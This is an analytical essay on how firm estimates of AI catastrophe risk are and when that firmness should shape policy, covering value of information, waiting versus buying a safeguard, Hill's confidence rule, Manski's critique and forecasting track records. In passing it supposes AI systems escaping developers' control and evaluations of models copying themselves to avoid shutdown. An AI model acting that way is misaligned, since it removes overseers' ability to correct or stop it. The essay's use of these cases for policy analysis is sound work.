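A government that must make a final decision today can ignore firmness if it cares only about expected loss. But governments can often delay a decision, and then the estimates from advisers A and B may justify different policies even though both are 10%. Suppose a safeguard costs 8 units and would eliminate the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100.

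### Buying now or waiting two years

By adviser A's estimate, the expected loss without the safeguard is 10 units, so buying it saves an expected 2 units. She expects her estimate to still be 10% in two years, so the government would then face the same choice at the same price. It gains nothing by waiting, and should buy now if there is any chance that it couldn't buy later.

Adviser B's estimate also implies that buying is 2 units better than never buying. But the government could wait two years and buy only if his estimate rises.

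| B's estimate in two years | Chance | Best choice then | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | Buy, because the expected loss is 30 | 8 |
| 5% | 80% | Don't buy, because the expected loss is 5 | 5 |
| Average | | | 5.6 |

Waiting therefore costs 2.4 units less than buying now. The danger is that the government may lose the chance to act, for example because a developer has published a model that anyone can copy. If that happens, the expected loss is 10 units again. With a probability q of losing the option, the cost of waiting is:

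(1 − q) × 5.6 + q × 10 = 5.6 + 4.4q

This reaches 8 when q is about 55%, so on B's estimate the government should wait unless its chance of losing the option is higher than that.

That threshold is surprisingly high, and it depends on four assumptions: no catastrophe can happen during the two years, the price stays at 8, the evidence arrives on time, and the government can't get its money back after buying the safeguard. The next table relaxes them one at a time. The first two rows assume that the government is sure to keep the option.

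| Change | The government should wait if |
|---|---|
| Part of the risk falls within the two years | Less than about 43% of it does |
| The safeguard gets more expensive | The later price is below 20 |
| The evidence has only a 50% chance of arriving | The chance of losing the option is below 37.5% |
| The government can lose the option only if the evidence is bad | The overall chance of losing it is below about 11% |

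The last row is the most worrying for AI. Losing the safeguard as an option does harm only in the 30% case, because the government doesn't want the safeguard if B's estimate falls to 5%. If the bad news is that an AI system has already escaped its developers' control, the evidence would arrive just as the safeguard stopped being available. Even a small chance of that is a strong reason to act early.

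A refund would change the answer too. If the government could cancel the safeguard after two years and get all its money back, buying now would also cost 5.6 units on average, and people would be protected in the meantime. A full refund would also make buying now worthwhile at a price of 20, which is too high if the 10% is firm. On B's estimate, buying now would then cost 8, compared with 10 for never buying. Low firmness can therefore be a reason to act early if the action is easy to undo and the chance to take it may not last.

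### What the evidence is worth

The government can expect to do 2.4 units better if it sees the evidence before deciding. This gain is the decision value of information, and the government should pay up to that much for a study that produced B's evidence today. The value depends on the price of the safeguard.

| Price of safeguard | Choice at 10% | Cost of deciding now | Cost with the evidence first | Decision value |
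|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Buy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | Buy | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | Either | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | Don't buy | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 35 | Don't buy | 10 | 10 | 0 |

B's estimate is equally unstable in every row, and the evidence always has an informativeness score of 14%. But at a price of 4 or 35, nothing he could learn would change the decision, so the government can ignore how firm his estimate is.

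Firmness matters to a government that minimizes expected loss only if evidence could arrive in time to reverse the choice, and only if acting or waiting is hard to undo. If the government could switch the safeguard on and off at will and pay by the day, it could simply follow its latest estimate.

### Good's theorem

Keynes asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge, and he found the question "highly perplexing". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the answer that decision theorists eventually gave. Frank Ramsey worked it out in an unpublished note, "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge", which Skyrms found in an archive in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Savage proved the result independently in 1954. The result is usually named after I.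 J. Good, who gave a short proof in 1967.

Good's theorem states that if evidence is free, looking at it before you decide never makes your expected result worse, as judged by your own probabilities. The proof is that seeing the evidence lets you pick the best action for each possible finding, instead of a single action for all of them. You could still pick the same action every time, so you can't expect to do worse.

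The safeguard shows how this works. Each entry is the cost of a choice multiplied by the probability of the finding.

| | Evidence takes B to 30% | Evidence takes B to 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 1.6 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Don't buy | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Cheaper choice in each column | 1.6 | 4 | 5.6 |

The evidence lets the government take the cheaper entry in each column instead of having to choose a whole row. The gain is zero only if the same action is best whatever the evidence shows, as at a price of 4 or 35.

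The theorem gives only limited support to delay, because it assumes that waiting does no harm, and a government that waits two years for evidence might lose the option to act. The expected gain of 2.4 units also depends on B's own probabilities, so it is wrong if he is wrong about what he will learn.

Good's result also requires a single probability function. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) shows that the result does not carry over to the plausible decision rules for people with imprecise beliefs. Some of those rules permit a person to avoid free evidence, while others require them to avoid it. The paper favors the permissive rules.

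### Caution without any prospect of learning

On the argument so far, a government has no reason to distinguish two advisers if neither will learn anything in time. The philosopher Brian Hill disagrees. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018), he imagines two patients who each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The tests all agree for one patient but conflict for the other. Hill thinks a doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient, even if no more tests are possible. He knows of the reply that firmness already shows in how a credence responds to new evidence, but he thinks that reply is about learning and gives firmness no role in the choice itself.

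His rule is that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence you need in a belief before you rely on it. An adviser gives a series of increasingly wide ranges, with more confidence in each than in the last. The decision maker uses a narrow range for minor decisions and a wide one for major ones.

Suppose adviser B has low confidence in exactly 10%, moderate confidence in 7% to 14%, and high confidence in 5% to 30%. A government that uses the worst case within the chosen range could then decide as follows.

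| Possible loss | Price of protection | Range used | Worst expected loss | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 10% only | 0.1 | No |
| 100 | 15 | 5% to 30% | 30 | Yes |

Every amount in the second row is 100 times larger, so someone maximizing expected value would make the same choice in both rows. Under Hill's rule, the larger stakes reverse the choice. An adviser highly confident in exactly 10% would recommend against buying in both rows, so firmness changes the decision even though nobody expects to learn anything.

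Under the rule, experts also say how much confidence they have in each range, and politicians decide how much confidence a decision requires. Hill thinks this division of work is an advantage over reporting a single range, because a minister who hears only "5% to 30%" can't tell whether the width comes from the evidence or from the adviser's caution.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, apply the rule to findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which often attaches a confidence rating to a range of probabilities. For example, the panel had medium confidence that there was at most a 10% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 6°C. Someone planning a project of moderate importance could rely on that 10% limit. A decision with much more at stake would require high confidence, so the planner would have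 to allow for a probability above 10%.

This use of the panel's ratings is controversial. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the panel could not apply a related model coherently, and that trying to could mislead people. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defended their proposal against a critic in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*. The ratings are also hard to use in practice because the panel's reports usually leave gaps that someone has to fill. For example, a report may give the confidence for one range but not for a slightly wider one.

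Hill presents his rule as a way to avoid the extreme caution of always assuming the worst, because it reserves that caution for important decisions. But decisions about AI catastrophe, where human extinction is at stake, are about as important as decisions get. A government following Hill's rule would always use its widest range for them, which amounts to applying the ordinary worst-case rule.

### The expected-value reply

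The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, gives this advice on climate policy: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". He thinks people should do their best with the probabilities even if they are shaky.

A government that judges its choices by their worst outcome could give up a large saving to avoid a tiny risk. If the original safeguard is priced at 8, waiting would cost the government 8 if the estimate rose to 30% and 5 if it fell, so the worst outcome of waiting costs the same as buying now. Any chance of losing the option, even one in a million, then makes buying now look better, although waiting would save 2.4 units on average. In other cases, such as a bet on a painted coin, the worst-case rule can make people pay to avoid seeing free evidence.

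Rules that penalize low firmness can also treat equal risks unequally. One family of rules, which economists call smooth ambiguity models, keeps B's 80% and 20% weights but counts the bad case more heavily. Suppose a government squares each possible expected loss, takes the weighted average and then takes the square root. With A's firm 10% it gets 10 units. With B's estimate it gets:

√(0.2 × 30² + 0.8 × 5²) = √200 = 14.1 units

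It would then refuse to pay 11 units to remove a well-understood danger, but would pay 14 to remove a poorly understood one with the same probability and loss. Over many such decisions, it would spend more and prevent less harm by its own estimates. Hill reports a similar objection to these models, that a 20% chance of a 50% chance of winning a prize should be worth as much as a 10% chance of winning it.

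The economist Massimo Marinacci has replied that people may reasonably feel differently about chance in the world than about their own ignorance. That distinction is plausible for an urn, where the proportion of balls of each color is a fact, but harder to apply to human extinction, where nobody can identify the part of the risk that comes from chance.

In reply to the broader case for expected value, Hill argues that the approach's problems with severe uncertainty outweigh any advantage it has across a series of decisions. The case for expected value seems stronger than Hill's for a government that has to spread a budget across many dangers. But the calculation requires the 80% and 20% probabilities. If B can give only a range, the government can't work out that the expected loss from waiting is 5.6, only that it is between 5 and 8 if the option stays open.

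### Manski and false certainty

The economist Charles Manski has long criticized "incredible certitude", his term for the habit of giving exact predictions that the evidence can't support. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2018) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how bills will affect the US federal deficit. In 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would save $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high figure.

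His practical argument resembles the waiting calculation. Policymakers who believe a prediction is exact will see no value in research that might improve it, or in policies designed to help them learn. A minister who takes B's 10% as exact would buy the safeguard at once, without considering what evidence might soon arrive.

Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari calculated that, on assumptions they found credible, between 1.7% and 61.8% of people in New York had caught the coronavirus by April 24, 2020. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2020) doubted that anyone could find the best policy from such data, and preferred a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

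If the government buys the safeguard, its largest regret is 3 units, which occurs if the right figure was 5% and it paid 8 to avoid a loss of 5. If it doesn't buy, its largest regret is 22, which occurs if the right figure was 30%. So the government should buy. If it could buy part of the safeguard, covering 88% of the risk would be slightly better, because its largest regret would fall to 2.64.

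Manski calls mixing policies diversification, and he recommends adjusting the mix as evidence comes in. Some American states could have kept strict COVID-19 lockdowns while others reopened, and everyone would have learned from the results. For AI, this could work for rules whose costs are uncertain, such as reporting requirements. It works badly for preventing a catastrophe, because one unregulated developer could endanger people in every state.

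In an article from Northwestern University (April 2026), Manski accused both mainstream and contrarian climate scientists of "a certainty that the underlying science cannot honestly support", and proposed treating climate policy more like insurance. The same criticism would apply to someone who is sure that the risk from AI is 10% and to someone who is sure that it is zero.

### Who has to prove their case

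When an estimate isn't firm, a policy decision still needs a default. The philosopher Huw Price thinks the default should be caution. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it, so those who want to set a danger aside have more to prove than those who raise it. He offers commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit for an acceptable risk to the species.

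By that standard, firmness hardly matters, because even the bottom of B's range, 5%, is 500,000 times Price's limit. But taking a risk seriously doesn't settle how much to spend on reducing it, and the difference between 5% and 30% matters a great deal for that decision. Price accepts that the probabilities will be rough, but he thinks we have to use them anyway whenever "'doing nothing' is simply one option amongst others".

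In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development. They argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to reject such restrictions, respond faster to new evidence, and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

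This doesn't justify waiting for better estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about extinction either way, so their position is close to that of the adviser A who knows little and expects to learn little. If they are right, waiting for a better p(doom) is pointless, and their case against costly rules must rest on what a government may legitimately impose.

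A commenter on their essay objected that uncertainty cuts both ways, so policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Uncertainty about how well the policies work matters too. Suppose we know only that the safeguard would remove between 20% and 100% of the risk. In the worst case, buying it would cost 8 and leave an expected loss of 24, for a total of 32, compared with an expected loss of 30 without it. A government that assumed the worst about everything would therefore reject the safeguard, so caution isn't by itself a reason to regulate.

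### Evaluations, triggers, releases and rules

A government that funds an evaluation of AI systems should ask whether the result could change a decision. For example, learning whether AI models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down would move the worried participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's middle pair from 22.9% to either 30.5% or 19.4%, but leave the skeptic at about 0.2%. If a safeguard costs 8 units, the worried participant would buy it and the skeptic wouldn't, whatever the testers found. At a price of 25 units, the finding could change the worried participant's decision, and knowing it first would be worth about 1.7 units.

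A **conditional trigger** is a rule that takes effect only if a named event happens. It suits adviser B, because the government can pass the law now and impose the costs only if his estimate rises. It also reduces the risk that the government will lose the chance to act. If that risk is 30%, a law that eliminates it is worth up to 0.3 × 4.4, or about 1.3 units. But B has to say what would change his estimate, because "10%, low confidence" doesn't name an event that could be written into the law.

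Someone also has to judge whether the trigger event has happened. METR's reviewers and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's early warning threshold had been reached. Deciding whether to act or keep testing would be easier if each side stated how firmly it held its view and which test would change it.

**Delaying a release** reverses the roles, because publishing is the step that's hard to undo. Suppose publishing a model would bring benefits worth 3 units and carry a 2% chance of a loss of 100, for an expected net gain of 1. If the 2% is firm, the developer should publish. But suppose three more months of testing would have a 20% chance of raising the estimate to 8% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.5%. The developer would then publish only if the estimate fell, for an expected gain of 0.8 × (3 − 0.5), or 2 units. The delay is worthwhile if it loses less than 1 unit of value.

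Low firmness was a reason to hold off on regulation in the safeguard case, and it is a reason to hold off on publishing in the release case. It favors the course that is easier to reverse in both cases, so it is not a general argument for or against regulation.

It makes sense to adopt costly rules now on a shaky estimate if they would be worth their cost at every plausible probability, or if the evidence will come too late. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (May 2026), a text on economic modeling, reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and a tipping point could arrive fast. For AI, both learning and the danger may be fast, so the comparison doesn't show whether to act now or wait.

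### Learning by waiting and learning by building

The waiting calculation assumes that the evidence arrives by itself, but much of the evidence about advanced AI may come only from building it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that may turn out good or bad, and that nobody can scale back once a firm has scaled it up. People learn about it both as time passes and as the firm scales it. The firm gains more than society does if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly, so it is too willing to take risks.

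Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator should cap how fast the technology can grow and revise the cap as evidence arrives. She sets it at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself with the information she has. The firm may know more than she does, but it is also more willing to take risks than society is, so if it grows more slowly than the cap allows, its reason is probably good enough for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. Under somewhat stricter assumptions, the cap is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

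The proof does not determine how high the cap should be, which depends on how people learn. Suppose B's evidence will arrive only if developers build a more powerful system. If building it has a chance x of causing the catastrophe before anyone can react, the expected cost of waiting is 100x + 5.6 × (1 − x). This is below the 8 units for buying the safeguard now only if x is less than about 2.5%. B should therefore say whether he expects his estimate to move by 8 points because time will pass or because somebody will take that risk.

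*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar distinction for business investment, comparing firms that adopt AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait. A firm that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organization, while a firm that runs a pilot learns this at a limited cost. The paper also cites a warning that waiting counts as a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later and its possible losses are bounded. A government that waits to act on AI risk may have neither a credible right to act later nor bounded losses.

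Recent arguments about AI policy differ in how much they depend on this.

| Argument | What it depends on | Would a statement of firmness help? |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo: limit how fast AI can scale | What people learn by waiting and by scaling | Yes, if it separates the two |
| METR and Anthropic: has a model crossed a warning threshold? | Whether more testing would change the answer | Yes, if it is about the threshold and not about extinction |
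| Growiec and Prettner: spend heavily on safety even if the risk is low | Whether this holds at every plausible probability | Only if the plausible range reaches almost to zero |
| Gowers: bring mathematicians into AI safety | How much their work would lower the risk | Only if it is about that effect |

The best-known dispute about acting before the evidence improves began in March 2023, when many AI scientists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is only weak evidence against the signatories, since a 10% risk usually doesn't come true. What people learned from scaling is a better objection, which a signatory could have addressed in 2023 by saying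 how much six months of waiting would probably change their risk estimate, compared with six months of building.

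## Whether statements of firmness add information or relabel a guess

Someone who signed the 2023 letter could have predicted how much six months of waiting would change her estimate, but skeptics of AI risk estimates have good reasons to think that prediction might have been just another guess.

### The case against ranges

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways for a forecaster to convince someone who doubts her estimate. One is to cite how often similar events have happened, as insurers do for car accidents. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

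A forecaster can also derive a risk estimate from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. But theories of AI progress rest on assumptions with much less support, such as that a human-level system will need about as much computation as a human brain, and they leave out loss of control.

A forecaster can also ask for trust because her past forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record could be long enough. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before their Brier scores could reliably distinguish them. That figure assumes they forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about 80,000 forecasts each, or about 800 if every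 event had a true probability below 1%. Nobody has such a record for events that rare, and it wouldn't include any extinctions.

The essay is mostly about single numbers, but a range has the same weakness at both ends. If no frequency, theory or record supports 10%, none supports 5% or 30%, and adviser B has replaced one unsupported number with two. If asked how firm those limits are, B could give a range for each, but he would have no more evidence than before. Using a model doesn't avoid this regress. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for that chance always ends with a guess.

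A wide range is also very hard to refute. If B says "5% to 60%", he can claim that the range was reasonable whether or not the catastrophe happens. A single estimate of 10% is almost as hard to refute, but a forecaster who gives many single estimates can get a bad average score. Ranges of probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule, and people blame forecasters less when they give ranges.

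Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a forecaster's real belief about AI risk is usually a wide range. Scoring rules reward her for reporting the average of that range, which may not be what people mean by her true belief. For example, B's average is 10%, but his median is 5%. B could therefore report his belief more honestly with a range than with 10%, without having any more evidence for it.

### What people can check

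Nobody can score B's 10%, but some statements of firmness are predictions that people can check. B, for example, predicts what estimate he will give in two years. Others predict whether a crux will occur or what median a panel of experts will publish next. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see a role for forecasts of nearer milestones, because several correct predictions are some evidence of a forecaster's skill.

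This allows the regress to stop. If someone asks how firm B's 20% is, the best answer is how often his earlier predictions of this kind came true. Until he has such a record, the government can check whether the answer would change its decision. Suppose the safeguard again costs 8 units, and the government has a 25% chance of losing the option if it waits. If B's possible estimates are still 5% and 30%, waiting is better as long as the chance of a rise to 30% is below about 35%. His 20% can be quite wrong without changing the decision, so the government doesn't need a range around it.

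A forecaster can also score badly by giving too wide a range, if the range is for a number that will later be observed. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 experts on the institute's panel put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. B could give a 90% range for the panel's median in 2028. The standard interval score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the observed value, and lower scores are better.

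| B's range for the panel's median | Score if the median is 5% | Score if the median is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 6% | 2 | 62 |
| 3% to 10% | 7 | 7 |
| 0% to 60% | 60 | 60 |

The widest range can hardly miss, but it always scores badly.

Questions like these need careful wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster waiting to see whether governments would act had learned something from the suspension, but her crux was still unresolved.

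Predictions about a panel are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the answers as probabilities, then revised its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects everyone to agree afterwards about what happened. She expects the share saying "rapid" to be close to either 100% or zero, so her average forecast is 25% but her best single guess is zero.

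### Scoring adviser B in 2028

In December 2026, B puts the risk at 10% and writes that he has a 20% chance of saying 30% in December 2028 and an 80% chance of saying 5%. He writes that his new estimate will depend on whether developers can control AI systems that outperform human experts. He also agrees that any estimate above 10% will count as a rise. Two years later, someone asks him for a new estimate without reminding him of the old prediction.

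| | He says 5% | He says 30% | Average he should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "20% chance of a rise" | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Squared movement | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Movement as a multiple of his prediction | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

Even if B knows himself perfectly, the square of the change in his estimate will be either a quarter of what he predicted or four times as much, so one result is only weak evidence of how well he knows himself. Suppose you thought the chance of a rise was equally likely to be 20%, as he claimed, or 50%. If he then says 5%, your credence in his 20% figure should rise from 50% to 62%, and if he says 30%, it should fall to 29%.

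You would need about 110 independent predictions to tell a real chance of 20% from one of 30% with reasonable reliability. Predictions about AI risk from 110 advisers wouldn't be independent, because the advisers would all see the same news. B could instead predict his revisions on many unrelated questions, but he may know how he revises his estimates about elections better than how he revises those about AI.

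He also controls the result. He might say 5% in 2028 partly to look consistent, which is a reason to have him predict the panel's median as well. He could also reach 30% for a reason he never mentioned, such as a war, without any new evidence about controlling AI. His score would be the same as if the evidence he expected had arrived, but the government would know he had been wrong about what would change his estimate.

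### How well people judge their own uncertainty

People usually give ranges that are too narrow. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6% did. B's range may well be too narrow as well. Nobody can say by how much, because we can't count how often ranges for extinction risk contain the right number.

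Experience in government doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

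Officials who were more certain tended to be less accurate, so a government that listened most to the surest of them would have done worse. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

Before answering, some officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was better than the others' (0.274 versus 0.291), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. They had learned nothing about the questions, so part of the others' certainty was probably habit.

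These were quick survey answers, and careful analysis may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident. He advises officials to treat their own 10% as closer to 40%. That correction depends on which statements researchers chose for a survey, so it would be a mistake to apply it to B's estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 questions to resolve from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Four were about AI progress. Three of these covered test scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

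| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four. But the outcomes all depend on how fast AI improves, so it is fairer to count them as one big surprise than as four.

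Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey of 421 people whose median forecasts were close on most benchmarks.

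Someone who has been surprised several times in the same direction should probably expect larger revisions than she used to. Those surprises don't mean that her estimate of the probability of catastrophe is too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risk.

### How far forecasters have moved

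The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) offers a better record of actual revisions, though not revisions to estimates of catastrophe. It compares forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in the summer of 2025 with their forecasts nine months later. Both times, they gave probabilities for how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

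The experts' average forecast rose by only 0.2 levels, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39. Individual forecasts moved much more, with 15% rising and 11% falling by more than one level, so many of the changes canceled out. A government that looked only at the average would have thought many of these forecasts much firmer than they were.

The movement also looks large for nine months. Since 26% of the panelists moved by more than one level, the average squared change was at least 0.26. The experts' average probabilities in 2026 have a variance of very roughly 1.3, and someone with those probabilities should expect about that much total squared movement by 2040. The panelists therefore made at least a fifth of that movement in about 5% of the time.

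The true share may be higher, because the 1.3 includes disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions, about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement and the other half from experts' own uncertainty. If that holds here, a typical expert used up about two fifths of the total. Either the panelists learned an unusual amount in those nine months, or some of the movement was the day-to-day wobble that Christiano described. Asking them twice in the same week would help distinguish learning from wobble.

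The institute could also have asked the forecasters in 2025 how far they expected their probabilities to move. Its report on the revisions mentions no such predictions. The probabilities can't replace those predictions, because they don't show how much of the total movement will come in the first nine months.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows named people who have repeatedly predicted when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 most moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart includes ranges, but its author had to guess how to convert many of them to a common 80% interval, and it doesn't show how much anyone expected to revise their own forecast. The author also argues that seeing how others have updated is a reason to update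 now.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which discusses another timeline model, reports that the researchers' dates had become only slightly earlier, but that better modeling and evidence had made the researchers "somewhat more confident". This could be useful to know, and it would be easy to test if they said how far they now expected their dates to move by the next update.

### A weekly record from AI forecasters

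In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. Its headline figure is the median of the four forecasts. At launch, the median chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

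That spread shows how much the models' estimates differ, not how uncertain each estimate is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model gives its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The project description doesn't mention a range around each probability.

AIRO runs every week, so it could quickly build up the history of revisions that human forecasters lack, if each week's forecasts stay available. Harford's October column shows why dated forecasts would help. It gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%, although its figure for catastrophes from any cause, 8.5%, was the same as at launch. Without each model's weekly forecasts, a reader can't tell whether the models had changed their estimates or whether AIRO was using a different set of four models.

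The second explanation is a real possibility, because the institute picks the models with the highest scores on an index of AI capabilities. If a new model that estimated 7% replaced the one at 1.5%, the headline figure would rise from 6% to at least 6.5%, even if nothing new had been learned about AI risk.

Some of the weekly changes will also be noise. When Kauk asked language models the same question five times on one day, differences between runs accounted for almost half the variation in single answers. AIRO's models do their own research, so their answers may vary more or less than that. If noise alone moved the 2050 forecast by one percentage point every week, then after about eleven years, with more than a decade still to go, the squared changes would add up to more than a rational forecaster should expect over the whole period.

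AIRO includes something close to a predicted update. At launch, its models forecast a top score of 176 on the capabilities index on March 10, 2027. They also forecast risk assuming a higher score, the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. Under that assumption, their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high, which would raise the headline estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the score in March is that high, anyone can check whether the forecast has risen by about as much.

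The result will be hard to interpret, because other news will arrive by then and the models may have changed. Alexander also reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

AIRO may also help with the missing reference class, because it forecasts smaller harms as well, such as AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, which we can observe. If small and large AI disasters turn out to have similar causes, that would make AI a little more like the asteroid case.

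### Honest ranges and informative ones

An honest range can still be uninformative. The interviewee who put the risk of extinction between 0.1% and 50% was probably describing his state of mind accurately. But if the loss would be 100 units, a government couldn't use his range to decide whether to buy complete protection at a price anywhere between 0.1 and 50 units. The range does at least give people a reason not to treat his opinion as a measurement.

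We can also learn about the speaker from a statement of firmness without learning about the world. If B correctly predicts that his estimate will move to 5%, he may have foreseen the evidence, or he may just know that he finds reassuring articles persuasive. The intervals Kauk collected have a similar problem. Newer language models gave higher upper limits than older ones, yet their estimates were closer together. The closer agreement may come from more accurate estimation of the risk, or from training on the same published polls.

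The 2022 tournament shows that knowing what other forecasters will say can be very different from knowing what will happen. It rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants who did this best also gave the lowest probabilities of AI risk. Yet participants who were more accurate about actual events tended to give neither higher nor lower probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters in future tournaments will start from the last published medians, and that their estimates will converge without any new evidence.

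Questions that resolve can help to separate the two kinds of information. If people revise their estimates because they have learned something, their Brier scores should improve, on average, by exactly the squared movement. B's score should therefore improve from 0.09 to 0.08. Nobody can check that for extinction, but B could predict how far his estimates will move on several hundred questions that will resolve in the next few years. If his estimates moved as much as he expected but became no more accurate, he would have correctly predicted his own changes of mind without learning anything about the world.

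Researchers can test a range around a probability in a world they can replay. Alexander says the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study conditional and causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game and see how often each outcome occurs. The same method would work for ranges. If a forecaster gives a war a 5% to 15% chance and it breaks out in 40 of 100 replays, her range was almost certainly wrong.
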